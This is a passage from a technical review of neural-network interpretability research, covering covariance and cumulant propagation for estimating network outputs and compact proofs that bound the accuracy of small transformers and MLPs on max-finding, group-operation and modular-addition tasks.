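where φ is the standard Gaussian density and Φ is the probability of falling below a given value. When μ is far above zero, the ReLU hardly ever acts and the formula gives roughly μ. When μ = 0 it gives 0.399σ.

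In the tiny network y = ReLU(|x| − 1), the hidden units ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each have a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. The input to the last ReLU is their sum minus 1, so its mean is −0.202. If the units were independent, the variance of the sum would be 0.682. But one of them is always zero, which gives them a covariance of −0.159 and reduces the variance to 0.363. In both cases, the estimate comes from pretending that the last ReLU's input is Gaussian:

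| Treatment of the hidden units | Standard deviation of their sum | Mean output | Chance of an output above 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance ignored | 0.826 | 0.238 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Covariance included | 0.603 | 0.153 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹² |
| True values | 0.603 | 0.167 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ |

Including the covariance reduces the error in the mean from 0.071 to 0.014, but it worsens the estimate for rare large outputs from 3 times too low to about 360,000 times too low. The true distribution of |x| has a longer upper tail than a Gaussian with the same variance. Ignoring the covariance widened the Gaussian, which happened to make up for most of this difference. An accurate estimate of the mean is therefore not evidence that the estimate for a rare event is accurate.

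Christiano, Neyman and Xu give a similar example with 15 frictionless billiard balls that start on the left half of a table. Treating the balls as independent correctly predicts that they soon spread out evenly, but wrongly predicts that any remaining excess on the left shrinks exponentially. The true excess shrinks much more slowly, because there is a small chance that all the balls start out moving almost straight up and down, in which case they stay on the left and never collide.

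In a larger network, the calculation carries a mean for every unit and a covariance for every pair. A linear layer with weights W and biases b turns a mean vector μ and a covariance matrix Σ into Wμ + b and WΣWᵀ, which is exact. The mean after a ReLU comes from the formula above. The covariance of two ReLU outputs is harder, since it involves a two-dimensional Gaussian integral with no simple closed form. Wu and colleagues credit Wright and colleagues (2024) with a series for it, in powers of the covariance c of the two inputs. For a ReLU, the first two terms are

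c × P(z₁ > 0) × P(z₂ > 0) + (c²/2) × p₁(0) × p₂(0),

where p₁(0) and p₂(0) are the inputs' densities at zero. The hidden units of the tiny network have inputs x and −x, so c = −1. The first term gives −0.25 and the first two give −0.170, against a true covariance of −0.159. This is an unfavourable case, because the inputs are perfectly correlated. In a wide random network most correlations are small, and the later terms quickly become negligible.

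Calculations like these long predate ARC's interest in them. In 1999 Brendan Frey and Geoffrey Hinton used analytic means and variances, including those of rectified Gaussian units, to train networks with noisy units. Gast and Roth (2018) passed means and variances, without covariances, through image-processing networks to estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. Fischer and colleagues (2022) approached the subject from physics and described each layer as a map from one set of correlations to the next. Kuang and Lin continued this line of work in 2026.

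### Cumulants

Covariances can miss relations among three or more units. Let X and Y be independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, and let Z = XY. Every pair of these variables is independent, but the product XYZ is always 1. Cumulants extend means and covariances to such cases. The partition formula defines them:

E[X₁X₂⋯Xₖ] = the sum, over all ways of dividing {1, …, k} into groups, of the product of the groups' cumulants κ.

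With one variable, this makes κ(X) the mean. With two, E[XY] = κ(X)κ(Y) + κ(X, Y), so κ(X, Y) is the covariance. With three,

E[XYZ] = κ(X, Y, Z) + κ(X, Y)κ(Z) + κ(X, Z)κ(Y) + κ(Y, Z)κ(X) + κ(X)κ(Y)κ(Z).

The third-order cumulant is what remains of the third-order moment after subtracting the contributions of the means and covariances. In the example above, it is 1. For Gaussian variables, all cumulants of order three and higher are zero.

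This suggests a broader presumption of independence, which is to set any cumulant to zero unless there is a reason not to. Setting κ(X, Y) to zero gives the original rule, E[XY] = E[X]E[Y]. Setting all cumulants above the second order to zero amounts to treating the variables as Gaussian.

Cumulant propagation applies this rule throughout a calculation. Christiano, Neyman and Xu defined it for arithmetic circuits, which only add and multiply, with Gaussian inputs. The algorithm goes through the circuit one step at a time. At an addition, cumulants add, so κ(A + B, C) = κ(A, C) + κ(B, C). At a multiplication, the partition formula expresses each new cumulant in terms of earlier ones. If the formula includes a cumulant that the algorithm isn't tracking, the algorithm sets it to zero. Wu and colleagues later refined the method for neural networks and proved a theorem about its error.

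In the tiny network, the sum of the hidden units, |x|, has a third cumulant κ₃ of 0.218, which reflects its long upper tail. The first-order correction to the mean output is κ₃/6 times 0.348, the rate at which the fitted Gaussian density falls at zero. It adds 0.013, raising the estimate from 0.153 to about 0.165 and reducing the error to roughly 0.001.

Tracking higher-order cumulants takes a lot of computation. A layer of 256 units has 256², or about 66,000, entries in its covariance matrix, about 17 million third-order cumulants and 4.3 billion fourth-order ones, counting every ordering separately. The 2022 algorithm could therefore take a list of which cumulants to track. This list is an argument in the sense used for heuristic estimators, and an early form of what ARC later called advice. A good list for a particular network would pick out the few relations that matter.

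Tracking only some cumulants can produce impossible estimates. Suppose X, Y and Z have mean 0 and variance 1, and the covariances of X with Y and of Y with Z are both 0.9. If the algorithm doesn't track the covariance of X with Z, it treats it as zero and estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, although the average of a square can't be negative. In this case, setting the missing covariance to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 fixes the problem and gives +0.42. For higher cumulants, the authors knew of no remedy that avoided an exponential slowdown. Rounding negative estimates up to zero would discard the information behind them and break linearity. Cumulant propagation therefore has every property on the authors' list except respect for proofs.

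### Compute exactly, then simplify

Gabriel Wu, who also wrote the paper on rare outputs with Hilton, described such methods in general terms in a Harvard undergraduate thesis, *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025). The method starts with a choice of a simple family of probability distributions and a way to measure how close two distributions are. Starting from the input distribution, the estimator computes exactly how the next layer transforms it (the deduction). The result is usually too complicated to carry further, so the estimator replaces it with the closest member of the simple family (the projection). It repeats both steps for each layer and outputs the mean of the final distribution. The projections are the only source of error.

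Covariance propagation is the case in which the family consists of all Gaussians. The nearest Gaussian, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the one with the same mean and covariance. In the tiny network, at least one of the two hidden units is zero on every input, so the exact distribution of the pair lies along two lines that meet at a right angle. The projection replaces it with an oval cloud in which both units can be positive at once and either can be negative, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. The rest of the calculation is exact for Gaussians, so this replacement accounts for the whole difference between 0.153 and 0.167.

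In these estimators, the choice of family replaces a separate list of arguments, since it determines which features of a distribution they keep at each layer. Wu suggests mixtures of several Gaussians as a richer family. Cumulant propagation beyond second order fits the description less well, because keeping the first few cumulants does not correspond to choosing the nearest distribution in some simpler set. Wu also points out a closely related method in statistics, assumed density filtering, which replaces a complicated distribution with a Gaussian after each new measurement instead of after each network layer.

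### No error bound and no standard

In 2022, no theorem bounded the error of any of these estimates. Christiano, Neyman and Xu had found that covariance propagation often gave much more reasonable answers than propagating means alone on small random circuits and shallow networks, where higher cumulants helped further, but they published no measurements. They noted that it is easy to build a circuit for which covariance propagation does worse than no estimate at all. They considered proving results for random circuits but were unenthusiastic, because such results would depend on the chosen distribution and might not apply to any realistic circuit. Three years later, Wu still warned that estimators of this kind often lack provable error bounds.

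Their confidence in the approach came largely from mathematics. They sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and judged that they could find a convincing argument from presumed independence for more than 75% of the conjectures. They cautioned against taking the figure too seriously, because they were judging their own arguments and had no formal test for whether an argument was spurious.

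They also had no numerical standard for a good enough estimate. Under their proposed test, an estimator given a sound informal argument should produce an estimate close to the argument's conclusion, and keep it close even if an adversary supplied further arguments. This works for twin primes, where experts broadly agree on the answer and a large revision would be a major discovery, but there is no such consensus about the average output of a particular network.

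Estimates can also be judged against random sampling, a standard that doesn't depend on expert opinion and that ARC adopted in 2025. In the tiny network, the estimate that uses covariance has a squared error equal to the mean squared error from averaging about 640 random runs. Adding the third cumulant raises the equivalent number of runs to roughly 90,000. Calculating both figures requires the true mean, which for this network takes one integral. For a network too large to solve, the 2022 method would output an estimate without indicating whether its error was closer to 0.001 or to 0.1.

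## Compact proofs of a small transformer's accuracy (2024)

Alongside its work on heuristic estimates, ARC funded a project to find out what can be proved about a particular network by starting from an understanding of it. Gross and colleagues trained a transformer small enough that they could work out its algorithm and run it on every possible input. They then proved lower bounds on its accuracy in 102 different ways. Since they knew the true accuracy, they could measure how far each bound fell below it.

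### The network and what it learned

In the Max-of-4 task, the input is a sequence of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and the right answer is the largest of them. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, equally likely sequences. Each number is a separate token, a symbol with no built-in order, so the network has to learn from examples that 31 is more than 30. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies of the network from different random starting points. Each copy was trained on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the total, and training took under an hour on one processor. On average, the copies answer 99.92% of all sequences correctly.

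Transformers are the networks behind today's language models. They normally have many layers, and each layer combines an MLP with attention, which moves information between positions in the sequence. This transformer has one attention layer, no MLP and only 8,320 weights. It gives each of the four positions a score sᵢ, which depends on the token there and on the last token in the sequence. A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

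αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃) + exp(s₄)).

The attention weights are positive and add up to 1. The network outputs 64 numbers called logits, one for each possible answer, and its answer is the token with the largest logit. Each token adds to the logits in proportion to its attention weight. The last token also adds to the logits without going through attention.

The vocabulary has only 64 tokens, so multiplying the weight matrices together reduces the network to a few lookup tables. The attention table (the QK circuit) gives a score for every pair of last token and attended token. The copying table (the OV circuit) gives the amount each attended token adds to each logit, and the direct table gives the amount the last token adds by itself. These three tables each have 64 × 64 entries. Two smaller tables give the effects of position.

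The attention scores hardly depend on the last token, and they rise by about 1.24 for each increase of 1 in the attended number. Because softmax takes exponentials, each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. In the copying table, a token raises its own logit by about 21.7 more than it raises the average other logit. The network therefore attends mostly to the largest number and copies it. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only one sequence in 7,000 contains nothing larger. Position hardly matters, since setting its effect on the attention scores to zero changed the average accuracy from 99.92% to 99.93%.

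Sequences with close numbers are harder. In the sequence 31, 30, 30, 30, the largest number gets 3.44/(3.44 + 3), or about 53%, of the attention. If the average figures held exactly, the logit for 31 would be only about 1.5 higher than the logit for 30. Entries in the direct table have an average size of about 2.5, so they could change the answer.

### What counts as a proof

Each proof combines a program C with a mathematical argument Q. C takes the weights of a network and outputs a number. Q shows that for every network M′ of this architecture, good or bad,

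C(M′) ≤ the average accuracy of M′.

Running C on a trained network then gives a bound b that is guaranteed to hold for that network. Formally, the proof is Q together with a record of every step in C's run. Q is short and the same for all 151 networks, so Gross and colleagues measure the proof's length by the number of FLOPs in the run. They measure the bound's tightness as b divided by the true accuracy.

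In Filan's *40* (2025), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, lead author Jason Gross stressed that a proof's length means the time needed to check it. The time researchers spend studying the network doesn't count. Some of the proofs include a table of numbers that, at least by the obvious method, takes longer to find than it takes to run the network on every input. The proof only has to store the table and check that it works.

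Gross also described the baseline that a proof using an understanding of the network has to beat. Someone who knows nothing about the network can run it on half the sequences, count the rest as wrong, and prove an accuracy of nearly 50%. This bound rises linearly with the amount of computation until it reaches the true accuracy.

Understanding a network helps by identifying which parts a proof can treat crudely. Interpretability researchers often test an explanation by ablation, which means replacing the parts of a network that supposedly don't matter with zeros, averages or values from another input. If the network still performs well, that supports the explanation. The experiment that set the position effects to zero is an ablation. It doesn't prove anything about the original network, because the real position effects aren't zero and might cause errors on some inputs.

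A proof has to use what Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation, which sets the unexplained parts to the values that would damage performance most. Any accuracy that remains is guaranteed. The bound therefore depends on how small the unexplained parts are and how much computation a proof needs to show that they are small.

### Brute force and the cubic proof

The brute-force proof runs the network on all 16.8 million sequences and counts the right answers, which gives the exact accuracy. Gross and colleagues put its length at about 2⁴⁷ FLOPs. Counting the operations directly gives about 67,000 per sequence and 2⁴⁰ in total, so the published reductions in proof length relative to brute force may be too large by a factor of about 130, though they are very large either way.

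The next proof has about 179,000 cases, a number that grows with the cube of the number of tokens. In place of the sequence 20, 5, 31, 12, this cubic proof examines 20, 20, 31, 12 and 5, 5, 31, 12, which have the same largest number and the same last number. If the network gets both right, it must also get the original right. Gross and colleagues call the sequences it examines pure because, apart from the largest and last numbers, they contain at most one other number.

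To see why pure sequences are enough, pick any wrong answer. Let vₜ be the amount by which attending to token t favours that answer over the right one, and let wₜ be the exponential of the token's score. The attention layer then favours the wrong answer by the weighted average Σwₜvₜ / Σwₜ. Call this average c for the mixed sequence, so that

Σwₜ(vₜ − c) = 0.

Each token now contributes a separate term to the sum. Replacing whichever of 5 and 20 has the smaller term with a second copy of the other can't reduce the sum, so the new average is at least c. One of the pure sequences is therefore at least as favourable to the wrong answer as the mixed sequence. The last token is the same in all three sequences, so its direct contribution doesn't change. The full argument also covers position, by taking the worst order of the tokens and the worst position effect on the logits separately.

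The proof has to use the fact that the largest number always gets some attention. A simpler argument would use only the fact that a weighted average never exceeds its largest term, and assume that all the attention goes to the most harmful token. Under that assumption, the largest number would get no attention, the network would never get the answer right, and the bound would be zero.

After testing the pure sequences, the program counts how many sequences the proof certifies as correct. For example, 3 × 31² = 2,883 sequences end in 12, contain 31 once, and have two numbers below 31 in the other places. If 29 of the 31 smaller numbers pass the test, the proof certifies 3 × 29² = 2,523 of these sequences. Any sequence containing a failed number counts as wrong, even if the network gets it right. If the network gets 30, 30, 31, 12 wrong, then 30, 5, 31, 12 also counts as wrong.

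The cubic proof certifies an average accuracy of 95.3% in about 2²⁵ (34 million) FLOPs. The figures here come from the final version of the paper, which Gross and colleagues revised repeatedly between June and December 2024. Early versions gave higher bounds, about 98% for this proof.

The same approach works on longer sequences. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks, and the cubic proof certified accuracies of 94.1% for Max-of-5, 91.4% for Max-of-10 and 88.4% for Max-of-20, all in under two minutes. Brute force on Max-of-20 would take about 2¹⁴⁸ FLOPs, roughly 2⁷⁰ times the training compute of GPT-3. For these longer tasks, they had to estimate the true accuracy by sampling, which gave averages between 99.5% and 99.9%.

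Random testing can give a better bound on Max-of-4 than the cubic proof if 95% confidence is enough. The proof takes 34 million FLOPs, enough compute for about 500 runs of the network, and 500 correct answers in a row would put the accuracy above 99.4%. The proof adds certainty, including about inputs that a random test would probably miss. Because it bounds the accuracy on each group of sequences separately, anyone can reweight the groups to get a bound for a different input distribution, even one chosen by an adversary. That bound may be much lower if the new distribution favours groups for which the proof gives weak bounds.

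### Getting below the cube

A shorter proof can't go through every combination of largest, last and third number, but Gross and colleagues found that it often doesn't need the third number's exact value. In the network they studied most closely, attending to a smaller number typically favours the worst wrong answer by about 43, while attending to the largest usually favours the right answer by at least 7. A number that is one less than the largest gets about a third as much attention, which reduces its effect from 43 to about 13. That could still outweigh the effect of the largest number. The effect falls to about 1.1 for a number three less than the largest, and about 0.3 for a number four less.

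The subcubic proofs therefore require all smaller numbers to be at least some gap g below the largest. They treat these smaller numbers as a group, using the worst value any of them could have, and count a sequence as wrong if any smaller number is closer to the largest than g. The gaps, usually between 1 and 5, make up the table that is hard to find and easy to check.

Some quantities still involve three variables. The right answer's lead over a given wrong answer comes partly from the last token and partly from the largest token. Checking every combination would again take 64³ steps. Finding the worst case of each part separately takes only about 64² steps, but the two worst cases may belong to different wrong answers.

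The "mean+diff" trick greatly reduces this loss. To see how the loss arises, suppose the last token contributes 10 or 11 to the correct answer's lead over wrong answer A, and 0 or 1 to its lead over wrong answer B. The largest token contributes −9 or −8 for A, and 1 or 2 for B. The smallest possible lead is 1 in both cases, so the network is always right. Adding each token's minimum across both wrong answers combines the 0 for B with the −9 for A. The resulting bound of −9 is too low to prove that the network is right.

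The trick moves the last token's average contribution into the other part before taking minimums. The averages are 10.5 for A and 0.5 for B. Adding them to the largest token's contributions gives a minimum of 1.5 for both answers. The last token's remaining contribution is never below −0.5, so the lead is at least 1, which is the true minimum in this example. The trick works well when the last token's contribution depends mainly on the wrong answer and hardly at all on which token is last, as it does in these networks. It raises the certified accuracy of the basic subcubic proof from 34.9% to 70.2%.

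Approximating the tables reduces the computation further. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, in order of size. The entries of a rank-one matrix are products uᵢwⱼ, so in a 64 × 64 table, 64 + 64 numbers determine all 4,096 entries. In the attention table, the first component is on average about 620 times as large as the second. The first component's u values are nearly constant, and its w values increase with the attended number. Attention therefore depends on the size of the attended number and hardly at all on the last token, which is the first half of the learned algorithm.

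A program can compute the rank-one part without multiplying out the whole table, but it also has to bound everything the approximation leaves out. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so the program needs the largest difference between two entries in the same row. For a row a of one matrix multiplied by a matrix B, Gross and colleagues use the "max row-diff" trick:

largest difference in aB ≤ Σₖ |aₖ| × (largest difference in row k of B).

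This takes much less computation than multiplying the matrices, but it ignores cancellation. If a = (1, −1) and both rows of B are (3, 0), then aB = (0, 0) and the true difference is 0, but the trick gives 3 + 3 = 6.

Combining ten ways of handling the attention error with five ways of handling the direct table, each with or without mean+diff, gives 100 subcubic proofs. The table shows some of them, with brute force and the cubic proof for comparison. The accuracies are averages over the 151 networks.

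| Proof | Certified accuracy | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Subcubic, with full tables | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| Subcubic, with full tables but no mean+diff | 34.9% | 2²¹ |
| Low-rank attention table | 67.5% | 2²² |
| Low-rank direct table | 63.3% | 2²¹ |
| Both tables low-rank | 61.0% | 2²¹ |
| Low-rank attention, with no multiplying out of the error | 31.6% | 2²¹ |
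| The same, with a low-rank direct table | 28.3% | 2²¹ |
| Low-rank direct table, with error bounded by SVD only | 0.0003% | 2²¹ |

The last bound covers only about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences, presumably ones that repeat a single number four times.

All the subcubic proofs take roughly 2 to 4 million FLOPs, so at this size the low-rank approximations reduce the certified accuracy without saving much computation, partly because every proof still computes the copying table in full. The approximations change how the work on the other tables grows, so they would matter more with thousands of tokens than with 64.

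### Proof length as a measure of understanding

Gross and colleagues compare the amount of understanding in different proofs by what they call unexplained dimensionality, the number of values a proof still has to get from the network after making its structural assumptions. Brute force treats the network as an arbitrary function from 2²⁴ sequences to 64 logits, which leaves 2³⁰ values unexplained. The cubic proof uses the five lookup tables, which have 12,800 entries in total, or about 2¹⁴. The subcubic proofs leave between 2¹² and 2¹³ values unexplained.

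Proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions tend to be shorter, but this is modest evidence. Most of the pattern comes from the large differences between brute force, the cubic proof and the subcubic group. Within the subcubic group, using a low-rank attention table halves the unexplained dimensions from about 2¹³ to 2¹² but makes the proof slightly longer. The relation is also partly built in, since a program with fewer unknown values generally has less to compute.

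The copying table was the only part that the team couldn't handle without multiplying out the matrices, and it was also the part whose workings they understood least. They knew that it copies, but not how its matrices produce copying. A proof can also improve understanding of the model. Replacing every row of the direct table with the average row hardly changed the bound, which shows that the last token has little influence on the direct contribution.

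A short proof can still leave out a fact that is central to a human explanation of the algorithm. For example, a proof can use the rank-one form of the attention table without anyone recognising that the scores increase with the size of the number. Gross and colleagues concluded that an automated search for compact proofs of this length couldn't be expected to find that fact.

They also tested whether a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound when the proof method stays the same. The 151 networks differ in how close their attention tables are to rank one, so the same rank-one explanation fits some better than others. For each network, they compared the tightness of the bound with the ratio of the table's first two singular values, which are the sizes of its first two components. The clearest trend was for proofs that bound the attention error by SVD, where

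b / true accuracy ≈ 0.00020 × ratio + 0.44, with R² = 0.41.

The ratio therefore accounts for 41% of the variation in tightness between networks, and for 22% to 42% on the longer tasks. The predicted tightness for a network one standard deviation above the average ratio is only about 5 percentage points higher than for a network one standard deviation below it. The positive relationship supports the claim that faithful explanations give better bounds, but the bound clearly depends on much more than how well this one explanation fits.

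Across all the proofs, the relation reverses, and those that use more understanding have looser bounds. Gross and colleagues presented this as a puzzle in slides for the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and in their paper they identify it as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Researchers use more understanding to make proofs shorter, and shorter proofs have looser bounds because they discard more detail. Comparing explanations by the tightness of their bounds is therefore fair only when the proofs are of similar length.

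Gross told Filan that the project began as an attempt to prove things about networks and gradually became a way to measure explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) also presents compact proofs as a test that can score an explanation from any source on both accuracy and simplicity. Gross thinks this would be particularly useful in automated interpretability. OpenAI had used one language model to label the neurons of another, and it was hard to know how far to trust the labels. A system that had to produce a short proof of a tight bound couldn't score well with explanations that merely sound plausible.

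One weakness of the measure is that a bad bound can come from a clumsy proof as easily as from a bad explanation. For example, the mean+diff trick doubled the accuracy certified by the basic subcubic proof without changing the network.

### How small errors become large bounds

The attention table is the product of four matrices, two that represent tokens and two that turn those representations into scores. Gross and colleagues removed the largest components from each matrix. The remainders looked like random noise, and their product had little effect on attention. In the network they studied most closely, it changed the difference between two scores in the same row by at most 1.85. Raising the attended number by 1 changes its score by about 7, roughly four times as much.

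Establishing this exactly requires multiplying the matrices, which is the work that the shorter proofs are meant to avoid. The alternatives give much larger bounds:

| Method of bounding the error | Bound | Equivalent change in the attended number |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all four matrices | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply some, then use max row-diff once | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Multiply the largest singular values of the four | 43 | 6 |
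| Use max row-diff at every multiplication | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the Frobenius norms of the four | 2,732 | 390 |

(The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.)

With a bound of 97, the proof has to allow for noise that makes a smaller number look 14 higher than it is. It can certify a sequence only if the largest number leads the others by at least those 14 steps plus the few it would need without the noise. A lead of at least 17 occurs in about 32% of sequences, close to the 31.6% that this proof certifies on average. With a bound of 2,732, no lead would be large enough, since the numbers only go up to 63.

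The same loss of cancellation makes interval propagation loose in deep networks. For random matrices of width 32, each extra multiplication should multiply the bound by about √(2 × 32/π), or 4.5. Applying max row-diff at all three multiplications instead of one should therefore make the bound about 20 times larger, and the actual increase was 17 times.

Gross and colleagues call this the problem of compounding structureless errors. An explanation can describe everything important about a network and still leave small remainders in each matrix. To prove that these remainders don't combine into a large error, one must either multiply them out or find a reason why they can't. If the remainders are random, there may be no short reason. Gross gave Filan the simpler example of randomly chosen vectors in high dimensions. These are nearly always close to perpendicular, but the obvious way to prove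 this for a given collection is to check every pair.

The noise in this network wasn't completely random, though its structure was far too weak to justify a bound of 97. When Gross and colleagues replaced the entries of the four remainders with random values of similar size, the largest score difference averaged 1.31 over 100 attempts. The true value of 1.85 is about four standard deviations higher. The errors are larger for larger numbers, perhaps because large maximums tend to have bigger leads and the network can tolerate more noise there.

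The team suggested relaxing the guarantee, either by presuming that the remainders are unrelated, as ARC's heuristic estimates do, or by sampling. Another option is to change the network. Gross described projects that try to train away noise that serves no function. That wouldn't remove interference from parts of a network that are irrelevant to one task but important for another. Gross suggested rearranging these parts so that their overlap is small for a systematic reason that a proof could use.

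### The limits of the study

The networks have one layer and no MLPs, and they perform a task that doesn't require a neural network. Gross and colleagues chose the simplest setting for asking whether formal reasoning about a network can be more efficient than brute force. They left MLPs, larger models and more complex tasks to later work. They also acknowledged that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about the network, whose algorithm they had already worked out with ordinary interpretability methods.

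The guarantee itself also has a small gap. Q is about exact real numbers, but a computer rounds the result of almost every operation, both when it runs the network and when it runs C. Closing the gap would require proving that rounding changes the bound and the network's accuracy by at most some small amount. Gross and colleagues expected that existing methods could prove this, but they didn't do so.

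The approach can work for large models only if people can explain those models in enough detail. Gross and colleagues consider this an open question for interpretability as a whole and don't claim to have a solution. Even a complete explanation of the important parts would leave the noise, which can compound through more matrices in a deeper network.

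## Compact proofs on other tasks, and doubts about their reach (2024–2026)

The Max-of-4 transformer had no MLP, and nobody disputed how it worked. Two later studies, both co-authored by Jason Gross, examined networks with a ReLU layer. One of them also used compact proofs to test other researchers' published explanation of a network, which conflicted with another published explanation.

### Two explanations of the same networks

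Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, trained networks to combine rearrangements of five objects. The 120 possible rearrangements form the group S₅. Given any two of them, x and y, the network must output xy, the rearrangement with the same effect as doing y and then x. There are 14,400 possible inputs. Each of the 128 hidden units adds a number that depends on x to a number that depends on y and applies a ReLU. It then multiplies the result by a separate weight for each of the 120 possible answers and adds the product to that answer's logit. The team trained 100 such networks on 40% of the pairs, and the networks' average accuracy over all pairs rounds to 100%.

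Bilal Chughtai and colleagues argued in 2023 that such networks represent x and y as matrices, multiply the matrices, and read the answer off the product. In 2024 Dashiell Stander and colleagues argued that each unit instead sorts the rearrangements into classes, called cosets, and treats all members of a class alike. The first account leaves out how the ReLUs carry out the multiplication, and the second leaves out what value a unit gives to each class, although a bad choice would make the network fail.

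The new explanation fills in these details. In one of its simplest circuits, the network has learned five numbers a₁, …, a₅, one for each place an object can occupy. For every pair of places (i, j) there is a unit that computes

ReLU(a at x⁻¹(i) − a at y(j)).

Here y moves the object at position j to y(j), and x moves the object at position x⁻¹(i) to i. If y(j) = x⁻¹(i), then xy takes j to i and the unit outputs zero. Otherwise, the unit may output a positive number, which lowers the logit of every answer that takes j to i.

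The right answer therefore loses nothing. For a wrong answer, the five relevant units take the differences between the same five numbers in two different orders, so the differences add up to zero. If the five numbers are distinct, at least one difference is positive, so the answer loses something. The amount depends only on how the wrong answer differs from the right one, whatever x and y are. An idealised network that follows the explanation exactly therefore gives the right answer the same margin on all 14,400 inputs, so a single run is enough to measure it.

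Both earlier teams had described individual units correctly. The unit for (i, j) depends on x only through x⁻¹(i), so it does not distinguish between the 24 rearrangements that bring an object to i from the same place. These rearrangements form a coset. The unit's weights also have the matrix form that Chughtai and colleagues found. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues prove that a unit's weights fit the new description if and only if they have both of the earlier properties. The earlier accounts did not explain how the units work together.

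### What the bounds can settle

To turn an explanation into a proof, the team wrote a program that takes the network's weights and a formal description of the explanation. The program builds the idealised network, computes the margin by which the correct answer's logit exceeds all others in it, and bounds how far the real logits can be from the idealised ones. An input is certified if the margin exceeds this bound. A false description can only lower the result, because the program checks everything against the real weights.

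They built one program from the coset explanation and one from their own explanation, but none from the matrix explanation, because it leaves the ReLUs unexplained. The coset program certified 0% of inputs for every network. It found a positive margin in the idealised networks, but the bound on their distance from the real ones was much larger than that margin. The program based on the new explanation certified at least 95% of inputs for 45 of the 100 networks, and its average was 50.4%. It took 0.75 seconds on average, against 2.20 seconds for running the network on every input. The gap should widen for bigger groups, since the program's work grows with the square of the group's size, while the work of running every input grows with the cube.

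The average is 50.4% because roughly half the networks are near 100% and the rest are at zero. When the team examined the failures, it found that many did not fit the explanation. In some, the five numbers varied from unit to unit, and in others, units for some pairs of places were missing. Leaving out all 45 networks with either defect raises the average to 91.7%. That figure somewhat overstates how well the explanation works, because the researchers identified the defects by looking at networks whose bounds had failed. But all 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier papers reported, so without the proofs the team might not have noticed that its understanding covered only about half of them.

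The explanation also fits some groups much worse than others. It failed for 48% of networks trained on the group of 24 rearrangements of four objects, and for 78% of those trained on the 60-element group A₅, though some networks in both cases still had useful bounds. Bounds on the loss, which also depends on how confident the network is, were too weak to be informative even for S₅.

A high bound is strong evidence for the new explanation, because a badly wrong idealised network would have been too far from the real one to certify anything. It doesn't rule out other explanations that would do as well. The bounds of zero for the coset explanation are much weaker evidence against it. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues acknowledge that turning an informal explanation into a program is an informal step, and that their conversion may have assumed worse cases than necessary.

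They make the opposite complaint about the experiments that Stander and colleagues used to support the coset explanation. Those experiments altered parts of the network and measured how performance changed. The team repeated them on networks that add numbers modulo 53 and got similar results, even though these networks can't be using cosets. Because 53 is prime, the corresponding group has no non-trivial subgroups. Swapping the weights for x and y cut accuracy to about 4%, compared with 1% in the original experiments, and replacing the ReLU with an absolute value improved the loss in both sets of experiments. Different results could have counted against the coset explanation, but these results only weakly support it.

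### An MLP that computes an integral

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied transformers that add two numbers modulo 59. Attention is fixed in these networks, so the MLP, which has 512 units, is the only nonlinear part. Earlier researchers had determined what the MLP computed only by running it on all 3,481 pairs of inputs, which takes about 456 million multiplications and doesn't explain the result.

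The network represents a number a as a point on a circle, at an angle ka, where k is a multiple of 2π/59. It does this for a handful of values of k at once. Averaging the points for a and b gives a point along the line at angle s = k(a + b)/2. To score a possible answer c, the network needs something like cos(k(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is right. The MLP therefore has to double the angle s, and the following identity does that:

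∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(2s − kc), with φ running from −π to π.

Each unit's input weights have an angle φ and its output weights have an angle very close to 2φ, so the unit gives the height of the curve at one value of φ. The size of its weights acts as the width of a rectangle with that height, and adding up the units approximates the area under the curve.

This makes it possible to bound the error for all inputs together. Yip and colleagues split the ReLU into x/2 + |x|/2 and applied the bound to the absolute-value part, which does the doubling. For any a, b and c, the slope of the curve stays between −2 and 2, so at a distance d from φ the curve differs from the rectangle's height by at most 2d. Adding this up over the rectangles, with an allowance for output angles that aren't exactly 2φ, takes time proportional to the number of units, which is less than the time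 needed to read the layer's 131,000 weights once.

The network they studied most closely uses four values of k, each listed here by its multiple of 2π/59. Errors are relative to the average size of the integral, so a bound of 1 would be no better than assuming the output is zero.

| Multiple | Actual error | Proved bound |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
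| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

The bounds are useful but 10 to 16 times too large. An overestimate in one part of the curve partly cancels an underestimate next to it, and the team found no quick way to account for this in the bounds. Of 151 networks trained from different starting points, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every unit. The actual errors were small in 82% of the cases the team checked in those 100 networks, and the median bound for that 82% was 47% of the integral's size.

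Yip and colleagues also found a gap in the accepted account when they looked inside the MLP. That account predicts weak logits whenever cos(k(a − b)/2) is near zero, but a formula without that drop fits the real logits better, explaining 98% of their variance instead of 86%. They traced the difference to a smaller signal in most units at twice the main frequency, which strengthens the right answer when the cosine is near zero.

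This does not yet give a bound on accuracy. The calculation leaves out the x/2 part of the ReLU, the biases, and the signals that bypass the MLP. The authors also call the approach highly labour-intensive and say it will need automated tools to be practical.

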